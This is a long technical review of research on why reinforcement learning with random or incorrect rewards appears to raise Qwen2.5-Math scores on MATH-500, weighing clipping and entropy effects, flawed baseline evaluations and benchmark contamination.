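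The proof requires one token to have most of the probability, which is usually the case in a trained language model. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions and at least 0.7 at 88%. Shao and colleagues' threshold is 0.83, so the top token is above it at most positions, as in their example of a token at 0.85. However, most of these positions involve little choice, such as when the model is copying the next digit of a number. The choice between prose and Python presumably depends on positions where the model is less certain.

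Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards, with three runs per setting. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both set to the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell. When they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose. They also tried a model with freshly initialized weights, which gives all tokens similar probabilities. Its entropy stayed roughly constant, as the two-token example would suggest for an even split. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) also concludes that clipping can raise or lower entropy, depending on which tokens it affects.

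In real training, unlike in the simplified model, all tokens share parameters and AdamW carries over information from earlier updates. To check whether these differences matter, Park and colleagues made four copies of Qwen2.5-3B after a first update. They then gave each copy the same second update except for the clipping, which used neither limit, only the upper, only the lower, or both. This test used correct rewards. Adding the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, adding the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006, and adding both lowered it by about 0.0009.

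These experiments support the claim that clipping favors common tokens, but they don't show that this improves math performance. Random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues saw clear improvements only in Qwen models. They argue that clipping has the same kind of effect on every model but helps only if the model's common behaviors are useful, as writing code is for Qwen2.5-Math.

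### The same limit under correct rewards

Concern about the upper limit predates the coin-flip experiments. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and academic researchers on training Qwen2.5-32B, describes how entropy dropped quickly under ordinary GRPO and the model's responses to some prompts became nearly identical. In the report's example, clipping holds a token with probability 0.01 to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08 and so can rise to 0.999. The tokens that reached the upper limit in training had an average probability below 0.2, which is consistent with this example.

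The DAPO team therefore raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. After the change, entropy stayed higher and the AIME 2024 score rose from 36% to 38%. A two-point gain on a 30-question test is weak evidence of better accuracy, so the effect on entropy is more informative.

Park and colleagues got a similar result by removing the upper limit altogether while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with correct rewards. Without the limit, average pass@32 on four mathematics tests was 58.5%, compared with 53.5% under ordinary clipping. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 38.2% and 38.0%. The upper limit seems to affect the variety of the model's answers more than how often they are right.

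Lambert quotes the DAPO argument in Interconnects as background to the idea that clipping explains the coin-flip result, but clipping has a different effect in the two settings. When the reward is correct, clipping cancels some of the push toward a rare token that appeared in a right answer, so the model learns less from that token than it could. When the reward is a coin flip, the cancelled push contains no information, but cancelling it leaves the opposite push unbalanced, so noise ends up moving the model in a particular direction.

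Clipping also can't be the whole reason entropy falls under ordinary rewards. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with a strictly on-policy version, in which every rollout comes from the current model, so clipping has no effect. In both, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. A correct reward can lower entropy without clipping, by making wrong answers less likely. A random reward doesn't do this, so it isolates the effect of clipping better than the DAPO experiments do.

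### Training without clipping

If clipping causes the improvement, removing it should prevent the improvement. Shao and colleagues trained with coin-flip rewards and removed clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the loss. In the other two, they made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect.

| Setting | Rollouts per batch | Rollouts per update | Updates per batch | Clipping |
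|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | active |
| Deleted from the loss | 1,024 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Larger updates | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | never triggered |
| Smaller batches | 128 | 128 | 1 | never triggered |

None of the settings without clipping reproduced the rise in score and code use in runs of up to 650 steps. Shao and colleagues also recorded the average probability the model gave the tokens in its own rollouts. This probability rose during training with clipping but stayed roughly constant without clipping, as their explanation predicts.

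Lambert writes in Interconnects that the team had hoped to see clipping make code more likely through "weird log-probability black-magic", and that they did. The hypothesis therefore came before the test, which counts in its favor, but none of the three settings changes clipping alone.

The two settings with one update per batch make an eighth as many updates per step as the standard run. After 650 steps they have made 650 updates, which the standard run makes in about 81 steps. Even with clipping, the standard run was still improving after step 150, so the one-update runs may have been too short. They would also be less likely to improve by chance. Random drift grows with the square root of the number of updates, so a model with an eighth of the updates would drift only about a third as far and have less chance of picking up a useful habit. We would therefore expect stable scores in these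 runs whether the gains come from clipping or from luck.

Deleting clipping from the loss is the fairer comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. Without clipping, the model didn't improve meaningfully on average across several random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in a run), but individual runs differed greatly and some reached high scores. A large gain from random rewards therefore doesn't require clipping. At most, these runs suggest that clipping makes a gain more likely, and they are weak evidence because they were few and very noisy. Shao and colleagues suspect that groups of 16 rollouts give noisy updates, which sometimes reinforce a useful pattern by accident.

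Removing clipping also removes the restraint that keeps training stable, so runs without it differ in the size of their changes as well as in their average direction. A more specific control would remove only the upper limit, as Park and colleagues did in their entropy experiments. That keeps some restraint but reverses the effect on entropy, so random rewards should stop favoring common habits if the explanation is right.

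Although Shao and colleagues' revised abstract presents clipping as the explanation, Mao and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe it as a conjecture.

### Algorithms with and without clipping

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues changed the whole algorithm instead, using random rewards as a diagnostic test. Every policy is equally good under a random reward, so an algorithm that follows the true policy gradient should leave the average score unchanged. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms, two of which have no clipping.

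The first of these, RLOO, is the plain policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline. It weights each of $k$ rollouts by its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

The second, REBEL, treats training as a regression problem. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, it adjusts the new policy so that

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y')}\right]\approx r(y)-r(y'),$$

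where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $y$ earned more than $y'$, its probability should grow more. With coin flips, the difference on the right is 1, 0 or −1 and averages to zero, so the best fit on average is to change nothing.

The other two algorithms, GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), use clipping. PPO gets its advantages from a separately trained model that estimates how good a response is likely to be, not from a group of rollouts.

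RLOO and REBEL improved the model with correct rewards but, as the theory predicts, left its score flat with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed the score considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

The contrast is consistent with the effect depending on the algorithm, and Oertell and colleagues blame "heuristics like clipping or normalization". Normalization, meaning GRPO's division by the standard deviation, can't give the updates a consistent direction, since the advantages still average to zero, but it can make the random movements larger. If coin flips assign rewards to eight of 16 rollouts, the advantages are ±0.53 in RLOO and ±1 in GRPO. With the same learning rate and a plain gradient step, GRPO would move the model almost twice as far. Some of the difference between GRPO and RLOO could therefore come from larger random steps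 rather than clipping.

The lower score with one seed is a problem for Shao and colleagues' explanation. If clipping reliably strengthened the model's common habits, and those habits helped with mathematics, GRPO should have raised the score with nearly every seed. Shao and colleagues did report consistent gains across seeds when they used clipping on the same model. The two groups may have used different settings, or the random part of the update may often be larger than the average effect of clipping.

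Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, and receives a reward for each choice. They made both arms equally good on average, so there was nothing to learn. The plain policy gradient favored neither arm, but GRPO favored whichever arm the initial policy was more likely to choose.

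This is the cleanest evidence that the algorithm itself can favor common choices, because a bandit has no pretraining, Python or leaked test questions. The result agrees with the two-token calculation, in which clipping limits a rise in the rarer option's probability sooner than a rise in the common option's. But it shows only the direction of the bias, which may be too small to explain a 21-point gain in a language model with billions of shared parameters.

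## Low starting scores and leaked test questions

Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain a 21-point gain on MATH-500. In mid-2025, critics questioned the score they reported for the model before training, which affects the size of the gain, and whether the model had already seen the test, which affects how to interpret the gain.

### Starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the coin-flip study, the one-example study and three papers on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's score for its untrained model with official scores from Qwen's developers or with standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained model. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the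 official or standardized score for the untrained one.

Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Chandak and colleagues cite 64.3%, from a standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Two other training papers, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, give 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model and test. Alibaba's report gives 55.4%, but for the full MATH test set, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement over the MATH-500 score.

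Chandak and colleagues blame the low starting scores on ordinary evaluation settings, such as the sampling temperature, the response length limit, the program that extracts the answer, and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. Anyone can fix these without changing the model's parameters. They concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model that sees no examples with an untrained one that sees several, but they think a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt.

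*Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper by a team mostly at Fudan University, identifies a more specific cause. A chat template is a fixed frame of special markers that separates the instructions, the user's message and the model's reply. Developers train instruct models inside this frame, but a base model has mostly learned to continue ordinary text. The Fudan team tested five models on MATH-500 with and without the template, always taking the most likely next token:

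| Model | Without template | With template | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% | −21.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% | −27.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% | −1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% | −0.6 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% | −4.8 points |

The 50.6% is close to Shao and colleagues' starting score, so the template probably explains most of the gap. The last column also fits their results across models fairly well. The two base models that score over 20 points lower with the template both improved with spurious rewards, while the three instruct models, which lose little, barely improved or got worse.

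The next table recalculates the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from each of the three starting scores:

| Reward | After training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

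Against the highest starting score, the coin flip adds nothing and even the correct reward adds only six points.

### How learning a format can look like learning mathematics

A scoring program can give credit only for an answer it can find. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems correctly but puts the answer in a box for only 50 of them, so it scores 50%. If training then teaches it to box every answer, its score rises to 70% although it has learned no mathematics. A ground-truth reward teaches this habit too, because a right answer outside the box gets no credit. On a plot of test scores, learning to box answers looks the same as learning mathematics.

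Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, which gives us a way to check this. The last column below shows the accuracy among responses with a readable answer, calculated by dividing the score by the share of such responses.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
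| SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The SimpleRL-Zoo prompt contains the same instruction as Qwen's default prompt, to reason step by step and box the answer. It just puts the instruction after the question instead of in the system message, which raises the score by 13.8 points to 63.2%. That happens to equal the score after 300 steps of training with the format reward.

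The placeholder text is the "Lorem ipsum" filler. The Spurious Rewards team reported in a blog post that it beat every established prompt they tried, including Qwen's default by 19.4 points. With this prompt, the untrained model scores within two points of the model trained on coin flips. Shao and colleagues found that other randomly picked prompts sometimes didn't help.

The increase in readable answers accounts for little of the placeholder's effect. If accuracy among readable answers had stayed at 63%, the rise from 78.9% to 84.1% readable would have added about three points. The other 16 points come from higher accuracy among readable answers. If "format" explains these gains, it must therefore include more than putting the answer in a box. Plausibly, some prompts lead the model to write the kind of solution it learned in pretraining and others disrupt this, but Shao and colleagues didn't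 examine how the placeholder changes the solutions.

The low starting score shows that the model could easily improve, but it doesn't explain why rewarding answers at random would produce that improvement.

### Would a better evaluation raise both scores?

The recalculated gains may be wrong because they take the score before training from one evaluation and the score after training from another. A better evaluation might add 15 points to both scores, in which case the original gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this by testing the untrained and trained models in the same way, because the papers' trained models hadn't been released at the time.

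Shao and colleagues trained the model separately with each of the five prompts, using the same prompt in training and testing. The model started at 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 55.8% with "Math Problem:" and 63.2% with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, but reached similar scores after training with all three. The better prompts therefore reduced the gain from training by up to 14 points. This supports Chandak and colleagues' view for at least that part of the gain. Shao and colleagues suspect that training can bring out all the habits that a prompt can, and more. Some gain would then remain even with a good prompt.

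Shao and colleagues have also moved closer to their critics' view. Since February 2026, they have warned in their abstract that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists three sources of unfair comparisons besides prompts. The first is unequal evaluation budgets for the trained and untrained models. The second is that trained models tend to answer confidently where the original would have abstained. Most mathematics tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses more often can score higher without being better at mathematics. The third is contamination.

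### Completing questions the model has only partly seen

MATH-500 consists of old public problems, many of which are online with their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper from Fudan, tested whether Qwen's training data included these problems. It cut off each question partway through, gave the model the beginning without a chat template, and checked whether the model reproduced the rest word for word. One question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words alone, Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

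The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing part exactly after seeing the first 60% of a question:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

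The LiveMathBench questions come from a May 2025 release, after the Qwen2.5 models came out. The sharp difference between old and new tests is hard to explain without contamination. Some endings are easy to guess, but Llama's score of 3.8% suggests that this is rare on MATH-500. The newer Qwen3 base models show the same pattern, with the 8-billion-parameter model completing 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions and the 14-billion-parameter model 43.6%.

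Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given 60% of each question's text. On AIME 2024, it solved four of the 30 questions (13.3%), whether it was given the whole question or only the first 40%.

These results show that the model has memorized many of the questions. It is less clear whether it has also memorized the answers, because a model that can reconstruct a question can then try to solve it. Qwen's responses to the partial questions contained coherent reasoning, and sometimes Python code. The Fudan team takes this as a sign that the training data included worked solutions, but the model could have produced such reasoning itself.

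The chat template also reduces this kind of recall, lowering accuracy on the 60% questions from 53.6% to 20.2%. A model that starts training with the template may therefore regain access to memorized text as it adapts, in which case the low starting score and the contamination would be parts of one explanation. But the template must disrupt more than recall, because it also lowers the average score over 16 samples from 9.5% to 5.8% on LiveMathBench and from 6.9% to 3.5% on AIME 2025. These relative losses are larger than the one on MATH-500, where the average falls from 68.5% to 48.8%.

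### Training on fresh arithmetic

To separate memory from ability, *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduces a set of generated problems called RandomCalculation. A program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins randomly chosen expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, in one to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems for each number of steps. A problem with five steps is

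$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2=8586.00036544592.$$

The Fudan team reasoned that spurious rewards should also work on new problems if the gains came from Qwen's general strength in mathematics, but should fail on them if the gains came from memorization.

A reward of 1 for an exact answer would be useless here, because the model almost never gets every decimal place right. The ground-truth reward therefore gives partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$, it is

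$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The middle term penalizes the absolute error and the last one the relative error. For the five-step problem above, the formula gives these rewards:

| Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 8586 | 0.9998 |
| 8585.5 | 0.75 |
| 8600 | 0.50 |
| 4293 | 0.25 |
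| 0 | 0 |

The ground-truth reward was higher for answers closer to the truth, so GRPO can favor the closest rollouts even if all the rollouts for a problem are wrong. The inverted reward was 1 minus the ground-truth reward, so it favored answers far from the truth. The team also tried a reward set by a fair coin flip and the incorrect-label reward from Shao and colleagues.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 for training and 300 for validation in each case. With the ground-truth reward, performance rose steadily and passed the untrained model's best of 16, which is its highest reward among 16 attempts at the same problem. A model that had only learned to produce its best existing answers more reliably should approach this level but not exceed it, so the result suggests real improvement at long calculations.

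Random and incorrect-label rewards made training unstable. They gave at most small gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. The team attributes the gains to learning the answer format. The inverted reward made performance collapse quickly. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best-of-16 score, even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards pushed it below its starting level.

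### Does arithmetic stand for mathematics?

The Fudan team concludes that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation and point to contamination. The results are good evidence that a random reward can't teach this model long arithmetic, but they don't establish the team's broader conclusion.

RandomCalculation tests an unusual kind of mathematics, calculating long expressions. A competition problem often allows several approaches, and much of the coin-flip gain on MATH-500 came with a switch from prose to Python. In RandomCalculation, the expression determines the method, and writing it in Python would help little because the model would still have to predict the digits. Spurious rewards could therefore fail here because the model has no better habit to switch to, even if they work on other kinds of unseen problems.

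Wu and colleagues' theory of model-task alignment also predicts this failure, because the model rarely gets long calculations exactly right. A better test would use new problems that the model can already solve fairly often. The Operation puzzles in their study are close to such a test, and random rewards did help on them.

Random rewards sometimes improve arithmetic scores too. A few of Mao and colleagues' OLMo runs with coin-flip rewards improved greatly on newly generated problems, so memorized test questions can't explain the gains. Chen and colleagues also argue that random rewards can help on uncontaminated tests.

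The Fudan team changed the training problems as well as the test, using arithmetic instead of the competition problems that Shao and colleagues trained on. A more direct way to measure how much contamination adds to the MATH-500 gain would be to give new competition problems to a model that Shao and colleagues had already trained. They did this with AIME 2025, and the gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared. Contamination could explain this, but so could difficulty, since the AIME is much harder than MATH-500.

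*Reasoning or Memorization?* also compares each model's responses before and after training, using ROUGE-L, a similarity score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. The paper takes the higher figure as a sign of recall. However, two attempts at a long calculation diverge after the first differing digit, so low similarity on arithmetic is expected whether or not the model remembers MATH-500.

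They also link memorization to clipping. On MATH-500, the model gives the numbers in its final answers high probabilities even before training, and Shao and colleagues' argument implies that clipping favors such tokens. On ten-step arithmetic, typical probabilities are nearer 0.5, where clipping has little or no bias in either direction. This would explain why the same coin-flip rewards help on one test and not on the other. But high probabilities don't prove that the model memorized the answers, because a model that has just worked out an answer is also confident when it writes it down.

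### Looking for memories inside the model

If Qwen had already memorized the answers, it is odd that it scored so low before reinforcement learning and that training on wrong labels could make it produce them. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by examining the internals of the models that Shao and colleagues had trained and released.

They began with perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a model. For an answer $Y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ after a prompt $X$, it is

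$$\mathrm{PPL}(Y\mid X)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\right).$$

A model that gives every answer token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity on the true MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. On LiveMathBench both perplexities stayed high, and in Llama and OLMo both rose. Yan and colleagues call this the "Perplexity Paradox" and interpret it as a sign that the model was trading general language ability for a shortcut from questions to stored answers.

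The fall in answer perplexity is suggestive, because the model assigned higher probability to the true test answers after training on wrong labels. The rise in perplexity on the full text is less surprising, because GRPO updates the model on its responses and never on the wording of the questions, so nothing in training preserves its ability to predict questions. LiveMathBench is also a weak comparison, since the model can solve few of its problems by any method.

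Yan and colleagues then tried to locate the shortcut in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model has 28 layers, each containing a feed-forward block that researchers often regard as a store of facts. Yan's team copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy returned. Copying feed-forward activations restored more accuracy than copying attention activations, and the effect stayed strong through layers 18 to 20 before dropping sharply at layer 21. The team concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of an answer and that later layers adapt to it.

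To test this, they put the original feed-forward weights back into parts of the trained model. The table gives accuracy on questions that they classed as wrong before training and right afterward:

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and barely affected questions that the model had solved all along. These layers clearly matter for the improvement, but it is harder to show that they contribute by recalling memorized answers.

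The main problem is that Yan and colleagues treat every newly solved question as leaked, which would include any that the model solved because it had learned to finish its response. This is a serious worry because the original model already gets 78% of these questions right on MATH-500 (first row of the table), whereas it would score near zero if it reliably failed them. Yan and colleagues attribute the 78% to contamination already present in the original model. It also means that most of the supposed failures came from chance or evaluation settings, as critics of the starting scores would expect.

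Yan and colleagues chose Minerva as a contaminated test because its scores changed so much under spurious rewards, but the Fudan audit found that Qwen could complete only 0.4% of its questions. Either Minerva leaked in a form that the audit missed, or layers 18 to 20 also support improvements that don't depend on memorized questions. Replacing only layers 18 to 22 of the original model with those from the trained model lowered its Minerva score from 50% to 46%, so the proposed circuit isn't enough to produce the gain.

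The control models give mixed evidence. Llama and OLMo showed no comparable pattern in their layers, but they also gained little from spurious rewards, so there was little improvement to trace to particular layers. Qwen3-8B is a more informative control because it shows signs of contamination. Its feed-forward weights changed in a similar way, with a peak at layer 33, but copying its activations gave results like those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that its memorization is weaker.

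They also changed the activity of selected neurons while the model was answering. At layer 18, weakening ten neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. These effects are small. The accuracies in their full layer-by-layer results are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 questions. If so, a four-point change is less than two questions.

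A more selective version gives the best estimate of how much the shortcut matters. A classifier reads the model's state at layer 19 and halves the activity of 50 neurons only if the prompt looks memorized. Yan and colleagues ran this on the trained model:

| Questions | Prompts classed as memorized | Accuracy before | Accuracy with neurons weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, newly solved | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
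| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The classifier distinguishes MATH-500 from newer tests very well, which supports the claim that the model processes these questions differently. But after the researchers weakened the neurons, the model still solved 109 of the 128 newly solved questions, so only 19, about 15%, depended on those neurons. The network may store other memories elsewhere, so 15% isn't an upper limit on contamination, but the result is far from showing that memory explains most of the gain.

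On LiveMathBench, resetting layers had the opposite effect to the one on MATH-500. The newly solved questions were less sensitive to the reset than the questions the model had always solved. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. Both groups must be tiny, since the trained model solved only about 21 questions in total. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that these layers deal only with memorized answers.

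The trained models improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and they improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training standardized how the model sets out its solutions and brought out abilities it already had. The model can't have memorized the questions, because they are newer than it is, and it can't have learned to solve them from information about correctness, because the random rewards contained none.

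## The clipping explanation re-examined

Shao and colleagues' evidence for the clipping explanation comes largely from a few noisy runs in which they removed clipping. In December 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got almost the opposite result.

### Runs with and without clipping

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems with fair-coin rewards. They report using the same settings as Shao and colleagues, except for the prompt. The MATH-500 score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token response, and never more than 0.2%.

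Chen and colleagues then narrowed the clipping range, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. If clipping caused the gains, a narrower range should make them larger or more reliable. Some runs still failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% accuracy regardless of the range. This accuracy is close to the 70.8% in Shao and colleagues' coin-flip run and the 72.2% that the Fudan team measured for the untrained model without a chat template. The successful runs may only be recovering accuracy that the model already had.

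The two groups' data agree better than their conclusions, because some of Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs also reached high scores. The groups disagree about how often a run improves, and six runs per setting are too few to settle that. For example, five of six unclipped runs might improve, compared with two of six clipped ones. If clipping made no difference, chance would still favor the unclipped runs at least that strongly about 12% of the time. Telling an 80% chance of improvement from a 40% chance would take at least 20 runs of each kind.

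Different settings may explain some of the conflict with Oertell and colleagues, who found flat scores under two algorithms without clipping. According to Chen and colleagues, that team limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate. A model trained in smaller steps is less likely to learn a useful behavior by chance, so the lower learning rate may be why some of those scores stayed flat.

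### How large is the clipping correction?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that clipping is too weak to matter. For a rollout with $L$ tokens and advantage $A$, they compare the unclipped objective with the correction from the upper limit:

$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\rho_t A,\qquad C=\sum_{t:\,\rho_t>1.2}(1.2-\rho_t)\,A.$$

They prove a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}|N|/\mathbb{E}|C|$. With their learning rate, 16 rollouts per group, 4,096 tokens per rollout and 0.1% of tokens clipped, the bound is 17.15, so the unclipped term is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

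The conclusion doesn't follow, because the bound compares absolute sizes. If all the ratios are near 1 and the coin gives advantages of +1 and −1, $N$ is about +4,096 for half the rollouts and −4,096 for the other half, so its average absolute value is about 4,096 but its mean is zero. The real clipping correction doesn't cancel like this, because above a ratio of 1.2 clipping acts only on positive advantages and so always removes an upward push.

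Over $n$ rollouts, the random part typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, while a steady push grows in proportion to $n$. If the push is $R$ times smaller than the random part in each rollout, their totals therefore become equal after about $R^2$ rollouts. Shao and colleagues' 300-step runs used 307,200 rollouts each.

| Random part divided by steady part | Rollouts needed to catch up | Share of a 300-step run |
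|---|---|---|
| 17 | 289 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 554 | 307,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 326% |

The ratio is at least 17 and could be far higher. At 17, clipping would have plenty of time to have an effect. But if clipping cancels the push on one token in a thousand and all tokens matter equally, the ratio is around 1,000, and the steady push would need more than three full runs to catch up. This calculation is crude, because a few tokens may determine whether the model writes Python or prose, and pushes on those tokens would matter more than average.

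The bound is also weak because it applies to the value of the objective, while training follows the gradient. For a token with a ratio of 1.21, clipping changes the value by less than 1% but removes the entire gradient that would raise the token's probability.

The figure of 17 also depends on assuming that no token ever has a probability below one in a million. When Chen and colleagues check their entropy result later in the paper, they assume one in ten million. With that value, the ratio guaranteed by the first bound falls from 17 to about 0.002, which is too low to rule anything out. Their runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than their bound is.

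### Why entropy can rise without clipping

Chen and colleagues accept the entropy part of Shao and colleagues' explanation. In their coin-flip runs on DeepScaleR, policy entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

The rise is surprising, because a random reward pushes equally in both directions. They explain it with a policy that chooses between two arms, taking one with probability $\beta$. For a small step size $\eta$, the expected change in entropy without clipping is

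$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]\approx -c\,\eta^2\,\Phi,\qquad \Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. $\Phi$ is positive when the likelier arm has a probability below 0.824, so entropy falls. Above 0.824, $\Phi$ is negative and entropy rises.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose a coin flip moves the log-odds up or down by 0.5:

| Split before | Entropy before | After a step toward the likelier arm | After a step away from it | Average change |
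|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.663 | 0.663 | −0.030 |
| 82.4/17.6 | 0.465 | 0.356 | 0.574 | about 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.278 | +0.010 |

An even split has the highest possible entropy, so a step in either direction lowers it. At 95/5, little entropy is left to lose, and a step toward an even split adds more than the opposite step removes.

To see which case applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Chen and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. They estimated that $\Phi$ was negative for 358 of the questions, which fits the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

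Clipping interferes with the step that raises entropy. When the policy picks the two arms 95% and 5% of the time, a step away from the likelier arm raises the rare arm's probability from 5% to 8%, a ratio of 1.6, which is above the upper limit of 1.2. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for a one-token response with only the upper limit, and calculate that entropy should then fall slightly under their training settings. Park and colleagues' entropy experiments agree with this, and they got the same result when they added a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Results from two groups, covering several model families, therefore support the link between clipping and entropy.

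### When lower entropy helps

Concentrating probability on likely answers, like majority voting, improves accuracy only if those answers are right. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the DeepScaleR problems with harder ones from past AIME contests. Over 20 passes through the data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated with little overall improvement, and in one clipped run both accuracy and entropy fell. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved steadily in the early passes on the same problems.

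They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME problems without clipping. Entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. In one of the successful runs, accuracy and entropy rose together. An earlier formula from Cui and colleagues, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$ with $a>0$, therefore does not hold in general, since it predicts that performance $R$ always rises as entropy $H$ falls.

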